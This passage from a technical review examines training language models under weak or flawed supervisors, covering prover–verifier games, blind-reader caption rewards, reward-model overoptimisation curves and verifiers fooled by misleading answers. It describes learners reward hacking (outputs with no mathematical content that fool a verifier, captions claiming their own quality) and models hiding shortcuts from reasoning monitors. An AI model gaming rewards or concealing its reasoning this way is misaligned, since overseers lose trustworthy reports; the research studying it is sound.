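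Kirchner and colleagues think the equal-sized verifier failed because a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a model like itself. This is a reason to choose a verifier that differs from the prover, but it need not be weaker. A strong model from another developer might do just as well. Within the range of sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. When separate provers were trained to attack the verifiers, none found a weakness in a verifier with a hundredth of the compute after the first round. Some attacks still worked on the verifier with a thousandth until the fourth round after that.

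They also ran a version in which the prover had no assigned role and its whole reward was the verifier's score. This is how developers ordinarily train a learner on a weak supervisor's scores, except that the verifier still learned from known answers between rounds. In each round they trained the prover until fewer than a fifth of its answers were correct, then trained the verifier on examples from the whole run. This collapse in accuracy generally came later in later rounds, and the prover reached a higher accuracy beforehand when the verifier was larger. But in the pilot, people did not get significantly better at checking the solutions. The benefit to people in the main experiment may therefore have depended on the sneaky prover, and on using known answers in the prover's reward, as much as on having a small model as the reader.

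### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee argue that the legibility tax arises because a model uses the same text to find the answer and to explain it. They train a solver for correctness alone, then train a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work for a verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer and make it convincing, while in its sneaky role it has the true answer and must argue for a different one.

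The solver and translator are based on Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier on Qwen2-1.5B. On 1,024 test problems, the untrained model was right 9.6 per cent of the time, the trained solver 57.0 per cent, and the solver with its translator 56.9 per cent. A prover trained in the ordinary game was right 22.3 per cent of the time.

The comparison exaggerates how much separation helps. Kim and Lee point out that the prover in their ordinary game had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may be another main cause of its low score. The verifier also has about a fifth of the prover's parameters, a much narrower gap than the one that worked best for Kirchner and colleagues, who measured the gap in compute.

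The translator's accuracy follows almost directly from the design, since it kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time. Its outputs became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check. With a 0.5B verifier, they saw only limited improvement in legibility.

Separation also rules out any regularising effect on solving, because the solver finishes training before the verifier's scores affect anything. A weak verifier can therefore influence only how the system presents an answer.

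### Captions for a reader that cannot see the image

The text-only reader in *CapRL*, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, is about the same size as the captioner it trains, so its main weakness is that it cannot see the image. The captioner does not see the questions, so its captions have to cover whatever a question might be about.

A 72B vision model writes five questions for each image. A 3B vision model then answers each question four times with the image and four times without it, with the options in a new order each time. The filter keeps a question if the 3B model is usually right with the image and usually wrong without it. The first condition removes many faulty or very difficult questions, and the second removes those that can be answered without the image. About 75,000 images remain. Training on 20,000 of the discarded examples instead of 20,000 retained ones lowered the average score by 1.1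 points. The drop was probably small because the filter is strict and many of the discarded questions revealed very little about their answers.

*CapRL* also tested what happens when a model of similar size rates captions directly. The scores below are averages over eleven benchmarks, on which a fine-tuned copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answers questions from each model's captions:

| Captioner | Average score |
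|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, no further training | 39.9 |
| The same, trained with UnifiedReward (3B) as judge | 38.4 |
| The same, trained with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 42.5 |
| The same, trained with the text-only reader | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, no further training | 48.3 |

UnifiedReward, a reward model whose training data included many short captions, gave higher scores to short captions. The learner's captions shrank until it wrote only ":description". Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave higher scores to long captions, and its learner wrote lengthy passages that had little to do with the image, including repeated claims that the caption was of high quality.

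These differences most likely come from the task. A judge's preference for long or short captions directly affects the reward, whereas a reader's preferences affect it only when they change its answers. Size and access to the image cannot explain the differences, because both judges are about as large as the reader and could see the image, while the reader could not. The comparison somewhat favours the reader, because a version of the reader used in training also answers the evaluation questions.

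The same experiments provide a direct test of the instability that comes from the order of the answer options. *CapRL++* reports the effect of the number of readings for both images and video:

| Readings per caption | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.6 | 39.7 |
| 1 | 47.3 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 47.6 | 45.7 |
| 4 | 48.4 | 46.0 |
| 8 | 48.3 | 45.7 |

A single noisy reading achieves most of the possible gain, so the learner tolerates the noise well. But the noise does not help, because the noisiest reward produces the worst captions in both columns. The difference between four and eight readings is too small to be meaningful.

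### Long captions and false details

Rewarding a reader's success gives no incentive for brevity, so when *CapRL++* applied the method to video, captions kept growing during training until more than 30 per cent of them exceeded the length limit. The reader's weakness did not prevent this, and *CapRL++* therefore adds a length reward, which stays at its maximum up to 2,048 tokens and falls to zero at 3,072. With this reward, caption length stabilised and scores on the video benchmarks stayed about the same.

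The reader also has no way to report false details, so if a caption wrongly says that a man is wearing a red hat, the learner loses reward only if a question depends on the hat. On Dream-1K, a benchmark of video descriptions, training raised recall (the share of reference details that the caption includes) from 33.4 to 45.4 per cent but lowered precision (the share of the caption's details that the reference supports) from 89.4 to 82.3 per cent. For descriptions of objects in a second benchmark, recall rose from 29.9 to 54.8 per cent and precision fell from 80.3 to 70.6 per cent.

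Some of the unsupported details may be true but missing from the reference, although *CapRL++* acknowledges that longer captions also contain occasional hallucinations. The image captioner did better. On a test that scores captions by other methods, its coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7 and its factuality from 79.3 to 80.5. Rewarding a blind reader's success therefore does not have to make captions less accurate, but because the reader cannot see the image, only the questions can expose errors.

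### Notes that someone else could use

*AWM* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to an agent that answers questions about long documents. The agent retrieves images of a few pages at a time and must write a short note after each retrieval. At the end, a frozen reader tries to answer the question from the notes, without seeing the pages.

Before training, when given the right pages, the agent answered 181 of 500 questions correctly, but for 77 of those (42.5 per cent) the reader could not answer from the agent's notes. The agent had read the answer off the page but written down something too vague to use, such as that a chart shows trends.

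The reader, Qwen3-14B, is more than three times the size of the 4B agent. It is weak only in the information it has access to, so this experiment cannot support any claim about small supervisors.

The reward depends on who answers correctly:

| | Reader correct | Reader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent correct | 2 | 0 |
| Agent wrong | −0.1 | −1 |

A reward of 0 can encourage or discourage a response, because GRPO compares it with the other rewards in the group. Suppose one response in a group of eight gets 0 for a right answer with poor notes. Its advantage is about +2.65 if the other seven fail completely, and about −2.65 if they all have right answers and good notes. Training therefore tends to teach the agent to answer correctly first, and to improve its notes once it usually gets the answer right.

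Zhou and colleagues compared this reward with one for correct answers only, starting from the same fine-tuned agent. Accuracy was higher with the reader's reward, at 53.9 per cent against 51.6 on one benchmark and 60.1 against 57.4 on another. On the first benchmark, the notes could not support 17.7 per cent of correct answers before reinforcement learning. That share rose to 19.9 per cent when only answers were rewarded, but fell to 17.2 when the reader's success was also rewarded. On questions about tables, however, the share was higher with the reader's reward, at 23.9 per cent against 15.2.

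Here the agent answered new questions better when its writing was constrained, as it should if the constraint acts as a regulariser, but there are simpler explanations. When every answer in a group is right, a reward for answers alone gives the agent nothing to learn from, whereas the four-level reward still ranks the notes. The reader may also simply have taught the agent to write good notes, which help it answer. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the untrained agent's notes with better ones by GPT-4o, the share of correct final answers rose from 36.2 to 44.4 per cent.

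The differences are also small. The first benchmark has 1,082 questions, so a gap of 2.3 points is about one standard error if the two agents' mistakes are independent. The gap is probably somewhat more than one standard error, since both agents answered the same questions.

The reader reads each set of notes only once. If it succeeds on good notes 80 per cent of the time, a correct answer with good notes earns 0 instead of 2 one time in five. Zhou and colleagues note this variance and suggest averaging several readings, but they did not measure the effect because of the cost. The results for captions suggest that averaging might add a point or two.

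Unlike the captioner, the agent knows the question while it writes. It could copy its final answer into the notes for the reader to repeat, and every correct answer would then earn the full reward. Zhou and colleagues considered penalising this but decided against it, because a legitimate note often has to contain the answer. The reader still fails on 17.2 per cent of the agent's correct answers, so the agent does not always copy its answer into the notes.

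### A reader that only searches

In *SAGE* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the learner turns documents or past conversations into a graph of entities and their relations instead of writing prose. A frozen reader, a pretrained graph network, searches this graph for the k passages most relevant to a question. The reader is weak in that it is specialised to find evidence and cannot reason from it.

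The learner's reward combines recall (the share of supporting passages that the reader finds), precision (the share of the passages it returns that are supporting), and two scores for whether a language model can get the answer from the returned passages. A penalty discourages duplicate entries in the graph.

Even a minor setting of the reader, such as the cut-off k, changes what the learner is rewarded for. Suppose two passages support an answer and the reader ranks them first and fourth. If k is 3, recall is 1/2 and precision is 1/3. If k is 5, the same graph has a recall of 1 and a precision of 2/5. The learner can raise its reward when k is 3 by changing the graph so that the second supporting passage moves from fourth place to third, but that change affects neither measure when k is 5. A graph fitted to one cut-off may therefore be worse for a reader that uses another.

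Wang and colleagues also used their system to replace the component that accesses stored memories in three existing memory systems. Accuracy on LongMemEval, a test of memory over long conversations, rose by 7.4 to 9.6 points. The replacement includes its own reader, so the result does not show whether the graphs would help another reader.

### Whether other readers benefit

The people in Kirchner and colleagues' test are the clearest case of readers who benefited without having taken part in training. The evidence for captions is less direct and comes from using them as training data for other models:

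| Training reward | How the supervisor compares with the learner | Who else used the outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | A thousandth of the compute, same information | People with 45 seconds per solution | As easy to check as the starting model's solutions |
| *CapRL* | About the same size, no image | Three vision-language models | 2.0 to 2.6 points above the best rival captions |
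| *CapRL++* (video) | No video | Molmo2-4B and Molmo2-8B | 6.3 points above GPT-4o's captions |
| Zhou and colleagues | Over three times the size, no pages | The agent itself | 2.3 and 2.7 points above a reward for answers only |
| Wang and colleagues | Specialised for search | No separate reader | – |

For *CapRL*, the table gives the difference in average score on twelve benchmarks for the three models, each trained on a million captions. When both sets of captions described the same images, training on *CapRL*'s still gave scores 2.8 points higher than training on the stronger rival's. One of the three models gained 2.2 points even though it combined InternLM2.5-7B with a CLIP image encoder, neither of which belongs to the reader's Qwen family. The captions must therefore contain useful information that does not depend on how Qwen models read them.

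The gain is larger for video mostly because many of the questions are about when something happens, so the learner puts timestamps in its captions. On the three benchmarks that test locating events in time, Molmo2-4B's average rose from 12.5 with GPT-4o's captions to 25.9 with the learner's. On the other five, it rose only from 55.9 to 57.9. A stronger reader with the same questions would also have rewarded timestamps.

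All this evidence shows that outputs written for a restricted reader often help other readers, but the regularisation claim requires them to help more than outputs written for a stronger reader would. The ablations in *CapRL* and *CapRL++* vary the questions, the number of readings and the length reward, but not the reader. Zhou and colleagues list the lack of a second reader among their limitations. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning traces ranked in much the same order for weak and strong readers, which suggests that a stronger reader might have taught these learners much the same things.

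A fairly simple experiment could test whether a small reader encourages more widely useful captions. One copy of the learner would train with a 3B text-only reader and another with a 72B one, each using questions that its own reader cannot answer without a caption. An unrelated model would then answer new questions from both sets of captions. If it did better with the captions written for the 3B reader, at equal length, that would be evidence that a small reader has this effect. *CapRL* already has most of what the experiment would require.

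### Readable reasoning and hidden behaviour

The most serious objection to these rewards is that they may change what a model writes without changing what it does. Kirchner and colleagues themselves warn that training a model's reasoning to be legible may limit its performance and make it more likely to hide its intentions. This was one of their reasons for suggesting a separate translator.

A direct penalty on written reasoning is the simplest example. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut, but it can also keep taking the shortcut and not mention it, without losing any reward.

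Unlike this penalty, a reward for a reader's success falls when the learner leaves out steps the reader needs to reach the answer. The reward therefore favours outputs that include more of what the reader can use.

However, the reader seldom needs to know that the learner took a shortcut. Suppose a prover guesses an answer from a pattern in the problem and then writes a tidy derivation. A verifier that checks the derivation will score it highly. If the prover adds that it guessed first, the verifier may become less confident and lower the score. The reward would then work much as if it penalised mentioning the guess, even though nobody intended this. The risk is greatest when the supervisor scores how convincing a text is, as in the prover–verifier game, and developers rely on that text to monitor the model.

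Captions are at the other extreme. The developer wants the caption itself, not a record of how the captioner worked. A caption can be false or padded, but it doesn't hide a process that the developer hoped to observe. An agent's notes fall in between, because the agent may answer directly from the page and write its notes only for the reader.

Kim and Lee's design protects the solver's reasoning from this pressure because the verifier's score trains only the translator. A developer could monitor the solver's original reasoning and give users the translation. But the translator has to preserve only the solver's answer, so its explanation may have little to do with how the solver reached that answer. The original reasoning may not help much either if rewarding only correct answers has made it as unintelligible as the reasoning in Kirchner and colleagues' first experiment.

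To measure how often readability rewards cause concealment, an experimenter could plant a shortcut in some problems, such as a hint that gives away the answer, and count how often the learner uses it and how often it reports doing so, before and after training with a reader. There is some reason to expect these rewards to cause less concealment than a direct penalty on mentioning shortcuts would. When Yu and colleagues rewarded reasoning that a reader could follow to the answer, the learner's own answers generally came to depend more on that reasoning. However, their reader was a strong model, and the reward did not depend on how convincing the reasoning was.

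## Systematic errors that training learns to exploit

Random errors slow a learner down, but as long as J is positive they do not push it towards wrong answers. Persistent errors, which Gupta and Joshi call systematic, can push it that way because they depend on some property of the response, such as its format, that training can make more common.

### A supervisor with one blind spot

Suppose a learner gives three kinds of response. Half are correct, and the supervisor accepts 90 per cent of these. Nearly all the rest are ordinary mistakes, and it accepts 5 per cent of those. One response in a thousand is a wrong answer in an odd form that the supervisor always accepts.

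A learner that writes only the odd form gets the highest possible reward, because a response in that form earns 1, while a correct response earns 0.9 on average. The supervisor still looks accurate at first. It accepts 5.2 per cent of all wrong responses, which gives a J of 0.85, and its verdicts are right 92 per cent of the time. A developer who checks 100 responses by hand has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing any in the odd form.

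How far training goes in that direction depends on what holds the learner back. If the learner maximises its average reward minus a KL penalty with weight β, the best it can do is to give each kind of response a probability proportional to

p₀ · exp(r/β)

where p₀ is the probability before training and r is the average reward. Weakening the penalty gives these results:

| Penalty weight β | Correct | Odd form | Supervisor accepts | KL divergence from start |
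|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 0.1% | 47.6% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.5% | 90.0% | 0.7 |
| 0.02 | 77.1% | 22.9% | 92.3% | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 2.2% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 6.7 |

Training with the flawed supervisor works well when the penalty is strong. As the penalty weakens, the supervisor accepts more responses while the share of correct ones falls sharply. This is overoptimisation, in which the score rises while the reference reward falls.

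The problem starts while the learner's accuracy is still very high. When 99.4 per cent of responses are correct, training has removed almost all the ordinary mistakes, which the supervisor can detect. Of the mistakes that remain, 96 per cent are in the odd form, which it misses. The supervisor now accepts 97 per cent of wrong responses, so J has fallen from 0.85 to −0.07, although the supervisor itself has not changed.

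If the supervisor instead accepted every kind of mistake 5.2 per cent of the time, its initial error rates would be the same, but no mistake would receive more reward than a correct answer. Two supervisors with identical scores on an initial test can therefore lead a learner to opposite results.

Actual training may take a long time to move beyond the second row of the table, because the learner has to write the odd form before an update can reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi call a false acceptance exploitable only if the learner can produce its trigger often enough. A run of 200,000 responses, like those of Plesner and colleagues, would contain about 200 in the odd form even if training never made that form more common. If it started at one response in ten million, the run would probably contain none.

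### How far an exploit spreads

Unit tests can have blind spots too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies wrong programs that pass a unit-test suite already in use. If no test covers a program's fault, the program passes every time. The paper cites earlier work showing that such errors also limit the much simpler procedure of drawing programs until one passes. In the three-kind example, the first accepted response is correct 94.5 per cent of the time, and drawing more responses cannot improve on this.

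Some systematic errors delay learning without causing collapse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* concludes that the overall error rate is not enough to predict the outcome.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that an exploit spreads to new prompts if it is tied to a form of response, but not if it is tied to a particular answer. If a judge wrongly accepts "1912" as the date of a treaty, the learner learns one wrong date, but if the judge accepts any answer written in a confident official tone, the learner can use that tone on any prompt. Exploits tied to form lower the reference reward on held-out prompts, where a regulariser should raise it.

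Adding more judges may not help if they share the blind spot. The same paper finds that combining judges into a jury does not remove the doubts they share, and that the learner picks up those doubts as refusals. It also cites evidence that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with trained reward models. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2B learner against each smaller model and tracked the 6B model's score as the reference reward.

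They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the learner unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its KL divergence from the learner is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. The other method was PPO without a KL penalty. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gain in the reference reward:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

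Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In these formulas β is a fitted coefficient, not the weight of a KL penalty. A larger α means the reference reward rises faster with distance, and a larger β means the supervisor's errors cancel the gain sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Its gain at the peak is β times d. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to d = 0, because its slope is infinite there.

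Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found that one value of α fitted reward models of every size, while β fell steadily as the reward model grew.

For illustration, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5 for a small reward model and 0.4 for a larger one. Under the small model, the reference reward peaks at a gain of 1.36, at a KL divergence of about 7. Under the larger one, it peaks at 1.79, at a divergence of about 20. The learner trained under the larger model is already ahead at the divergence where the small model's curve peaks, with a gain of 1.63.

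With α fixed, the gap between the two curves is d log d multiplied by the difference in β, so the curves keep moving apart once d exceeds 1. If small reward models regularised learning, the curves should instead cross, with the small model ahead at long distances, where overfitting is worst. Testing the regularisation claim requires a comparison at equal KL divergence, and this one favours the larger supervisor.

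The test is reasonably fair to small supervisors, because even the 3B reward model differs from the 6B labeller and so has quirks that a learner could overfit. But all the reward models share the GPT-3 architecture, and the larger ones may share more quirks with the labeller. Gao and colleagues also relied mainly on one set of prompts.

### Noise and blind spots in the same curve

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to two kinds of error. Suppose a reward model's score is a response's true quality plus noise unrelated to that quality, and both are normally distributed. Picking responses with high scores then partly picks high noise. When the score is one point above average, the expected quality is above average by only

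Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the noise in the score is independent of quality and has a quarter of its variance, quality rises by an average of 0.8 points for each point the score rises. The gain is smaller than the score suggests, but average quality never falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues associate this effect with the coefficient α in their scaling laws.

For the true score to fall during training, the reward model's error must grow as the learner moves away from the responses on which the reward model was trained. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that more length is always good, and a learner can then write answers far longer than is useful. The paper suggests that failures of this kind account for most of β, the coefficient that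 describes the fall. β is smaller for larger reward models, which would then mean that they are more robust on unfamiliar responses.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same curve for methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences as the reference. These methods have no separate reward model, so the result concerns the size of the trained model. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. If small reward models do the same, the second premise of the regularisation claim is false for them. Their errors would favour exploitable responses, because a simple rule based on length rewards responses that exploit it.

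A reward model's size is not the only cause of exploitable errors. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons are about equally robust, whatever their sizes. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The size gap between learner and supervisor also seemed to matter little, though only two learner sizes were compared. The 6B learner gained less than the 1.2B learner, but its reference reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

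*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) examines the same question for prompted judges, and its results for learner size are mixed. It cites a study, not accepted by ICLR, that varied both the learner and the reward model between 0.6B and 14B parameters. In that study, the reward model's size mattered most, even when the reward model was far larger than the learner.

### More labels and unfamiliar responses

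A small reward model might be safe to optimise against if it had enough training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how far the data can take a learner. They treat the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the learner may move a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in reference reward is at most

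σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of responses that could answer a given prompt. The first limit applies because a learner close to its starting point can select only so strongly among responses. The second applies because M comparisons can identify good responses only among the 2M or fewer that appear in them. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further brings no more gain and risks overoptimisation.

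Because the logarithm grows slowly, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 roughly doubles the useful divergence and raises the possible gain by about 40 per cent, if we ignore p and the constants.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model as the reference and trained reward models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B on its preferences. When the labels had no noise, the square root of log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gain, though for the 0.6B model log M without the square root fitted about as well. The pattern also held when noise made a third of the labels wrong. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing responses using the same formula as the table above, so no learner could produce a new exploit.

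Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show why extra data may not be enough once the learner changes. A reward model usually learns from the starting model's responses, and with unlimited data it becomes the best possible approximation of people's preferences for those responses. If it cannot represent those preferences exactly, the best approximation for the learner's later responses is generally different, and more labels for early responses do not bring the reward model closer to it.

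Suppose quality rises with length up to 300 words and then falls, and the starting model's answers are all between 50 and 150 words. A reward model that can fit only a straight line will learn that longer is better, and it will still favour 600-word answers after training on a million more answers in the original range. Aouad and colleagues' model leaves out this problem because it gives responses no features from which a reward model could extrapolate wrongly. The mismatch will probably be worse for a smaller reward model, which can represent fewer patterns, although Ackermann and colleagues did not set out to compare sizes.

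### Two judges for the same learner

Plesner and colleagues provide a direct comparison of a small judge and a larger one, each predicting test results for Qwen3 8B's programs. Executed tests gave these scores on the validation problems, compared with 0.487 before training:

| Supervisor | Runs | Peak score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 1 | 0.704 (step 39) | 0.652 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1 | 0.871 (step 179) | 0.869 |
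| Executed tests | 4 | 0.900 | 0.884 |

Under the 4B judge, the learner's true performance peaked early and then fell while the judge's reward kept rising. The final score was well below the 0.812 that the learner reached when random noise inverted 40 per cent of groups.

Plesner and colleagues say that this pattern is consistent with overoptimisation but does not establish it. The reward rose on training problems, while the score fell on validation problems. The judges' behaviour suggests that the 4B judge may have given the learner too little information, rather than having a particular blind spot that the learner found. Both judges accepted over 90 per cent of correct results, but the 4B judge had lower precision, meaning that a larger share of the results it accepted were wrong. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, ranged from about 0.72 to 0.85. If two-thirds of results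 are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an F1 score of 0.80.

Parameter count may not explain the difference either. The 30B judge uses fewer parameters per token than the 4B judge, and it comes from a later release. With only one run per judge, the exact sizes of the differences are unreliable. But the 17-point gap between the two peaks is more than ten times the standard deviation between clean runs, and it is in the opposite direction from what the regularisation claim implies.

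### Reward models from 7B to 72B

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four sizes of reward model at Nvidia, all from the Qwen2.5 family and trained on the same 82,000 preference pairs. On RewardBench, the 7B model scored 91.98, the 14B 93.22, the 32B 93.56 and the 72B 95.15. Each then supervised a 7B learner.

The differences in training were larger than these scores suggest. The 72B reward model produced the learner with the best style-adjusted score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests. Adjusting for style lowered the score of the learner trained under the 7B reward model far more, which suggests that much of its apparent improvement was in style. The training record supports this, since the 7B model's reward rose as the learner's responses grew longer. Response length was much more stable under the 72B model.

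The learner trained under the 72B model also scored about 3 points higher on a set of competition mathematics problems than the one trained under the 7B model, although their programming scores differed by less than a point. Wang and colleagues report that small reward models gave more weight to a response's style than to its overall quality, and that larger ones handled unfamiliar responses better. This matches the falling β in Gao and colleagues' curves.

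### Accuracy and robustness

A more accurate supervisor is not always harder to exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B learner on mathematics with a two-stage verifier. A program first compared the learner's answer with the known one. If the program found no match, a language model judged whether the two answers were equivalent.

The second stage was needed because programs of this kind accepted an average of only 86 per cent of correct answers from a strong reasoning model, and as few as 78 per cent on a harder dataset. These false rejections are persistent. When an ordinary 1.5B model rechecked the rejected answers, the learner's best average score rose from 55.0 to 57.3. Training for longer did not close the gap between the two set-ups, whereas under the J model, purely random errors only delay learning.

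Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the 1.5B verifier to make it more accurate. On the difficult cases left over from the program, its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73, but the learner did worse with it. After about 450 steps, the training reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same learner fell steeply. The verifier accepted certain outputs with no mathematical content, and the learner had learned to produce them. The learner's best score was 55.6, barely above the result for the program alone.

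They went on to test many verifiers with 13 kinds of misleading answer. The table gives the accuracy of some of them on the difficult cases, and how often the most successful of six representative kinds fooled them:

| Verifier | Type | Precision | Recall | Highest rate fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1.5B | Writes reasoning | 0.68 | 0.49 | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B | Writes reasoning | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35.0% |
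| General-Verifier 1.5B | Writes reasoning | 0.90 | 0.86 | 28.5% |
| xVerify 0.5B | Verdict only | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.4% |
| xVerify 3B | Verdict only | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.1% |

A verifier's accuracy does not predict how well it resists misleading answers. General-Verifier and the 3B version of xVerify are about equally precise, but General-Verifier accepts misleading answers far more often. Huang and colleagues suggest that a verifier that writes out its reasoning is easier to fool because the text it is checking can influence that reasoning, whereas a discriminative verifier such as xVerify gives only a verdict. When they used the 3B xVerify in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout and the learner did not collapse.

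Larger general-purpose models were usually harder to fool but not immune. Across all 13 kinds of misleading answer, Qwen2.5-72B was fooled 1.2 per cent of the time on average, and its mathematics-specialised version 12.0 per cent. The 0.5B xVerify seems more robust than either, so a small supervisor need not be easy to exploit. That is encouraging for developers who want to save money, but it does not support the claim that a weak supervisor's errors regularise learning, because xVerify resists exploits by judging these answers correctly.

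A verifier that is not exploited in one experiment may still be exploited in another. In tests with a fixed list of attacks, misleading answers often fooled the original 1.5B verifier, yet the learner did not exploit it in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their learner was too weak to find the exploits. Such tests can also miss weaknesses. Meaningless text fooled the fine-tuned verifier only half as often as it fooled the original, but it was one of the main exploits that the learner found against the fine-tuned verifier in training.

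Verdict-only supervisors may have an advantage only when they are verifiers trained to compare an answer with a known one. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* cites a study of tasks without known answers in which learners easily exploited judges that did not reason. Learners trained under reasoning judges did well according to a stronger reference judge, but partly by writing outputs that misled that judge too, so even the reference reward overstated their quality.

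### When a penalty rescues the small supervisor

With a suitable KL penalty, or if training stops soon enough, a small supervisor's blind spot hardly matters. In the three-kind example, the flawed supervisor produced a learner that was right 99.4 per cent of the time. But the regularisation comes from the penalty, which is necessary because of the small supervisor's errors. With the same penalty, a perfect supervisor would produce a learner that was right 99.995 per cent of the time.

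In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the reference reward depended only on how far the learner had moved from its starting point, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty kept the learner from moving as far, much as ending the run sooner would have done, but did not increase the reference reward at any given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

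Wang and colleagues had to add such restraints when they used their 7B reward model. One was a KL penalty. Another was to average the loss within each response before averaging across responses, so that a long response no longer counts for more than a short one. The third limited extreme rewards by standardising them within each group and passing them through a function that stays between −1 and 1. The table gives the best checkpoint before training collapsed:

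| Restraints with the 7B reward model | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 |
| KL penalty and averaging by response | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 |
| All three | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 |

Together, the restraints let the learner train for longer and improve more. But between the second and third rows, the ordinary score rose by 2 points while the style-adjusted score fell slightly, so the last 400 steps may have improved little except style.

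With the 72B reward model and a different learner, training was stable without any of the three restraints. The ArenaHard score was 91.04 without them and 90.03 with all three. One would expect a regulariser with little to correct to lower the score slightly like this. If the 7B reward model were itself a regulariser, training with it should have required fewer restraints than training with the 72B model, but it required more.

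*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a different restraint that discourages steep gradients during training. On grade-school mathematics, a 0.5B learner trained with this restraint and a 1.5B judge performed as well as one trained with a 4B judge and no restraint. The first run took 84 minutes and the second 88. A developer might reasonably choose the smaller judge, but it matched the larger one because of the added restraint.

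As in weak-to-strong training, finding the best point to stop requires a trusted measure, because the supervisor's own score keeps rising after the reference reward has peaked. Plesner and colleagues ran tests as their trusted measure, but even at its best point, the learner trained with the 4B judge was far behind the one trained with the larger judge.

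## When weak supervision helps and when it misleads

Whether a supervisor is good enough depends on its error rates, which responses it gets wrong, and what the learner can already do, because the same flawed reward can ruin one learner and leave another almost unharmed.

### The learner's starting point

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* compares Qwen and Llama learners on mathematics, science and algorithmic puzzles. The researchers made training harder by using very few problems, putting wrong answers in the answer key, or training without a key. For each learner, they kept only problems that it solved at least once, but not every time, in 16 attempts.

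The runs with few problems had a correct answer key, so they show how readily each learner memorises. The researchers recorded the step at which the training reward first reached 99 per cent of its maximum. With eight mathematics problems, Llama3.2-3B reached this point at step 55, by which time its score on MATH-500 had risen by 10.8 points. Qwen2.5-1.5B took 170 steps and gained 32.1 points. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had seen more mathematics in pretraining, took 302 steps and gained 29.7. None of them improved much afterwards. A slow rise in reward seems to be a good sign, though the slower of the two Qwen learners gained slightly less.

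To test the effect of wrong labels, the researchers replaced some correct answers with the learner's most common mistake. With up to 30 per cent of labels wrong, most learners did about as well as with all labels correct. The Qwen learners still improved at mathematics and science with 70 per cent wrong. Llama's results in those subjects got worse at 50 per cent, as did Qwen's on the puzzles. In mathematics, Llama's training reward was nearly the same however many labels were wrong, so it fitted wrong answers about as easily as right ones, whereas a regularising effect should have made the wrong ones harder to fit.

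A learner that tolerates 70 per cent wrong labels still improves on the untrained model, but it may not match a learner trained with correct labels, so the result is compatible with the losses that Zhu and Kang found at every share of wrong labels. As in Yang and colleagues' experiments, a wrong label also does less harm if the learner seldom gives that answer. If a quarter of the learner's wrong answers to a problem match the wrong label, J on that problem is −0.25. It would be −1 if all of them matched.

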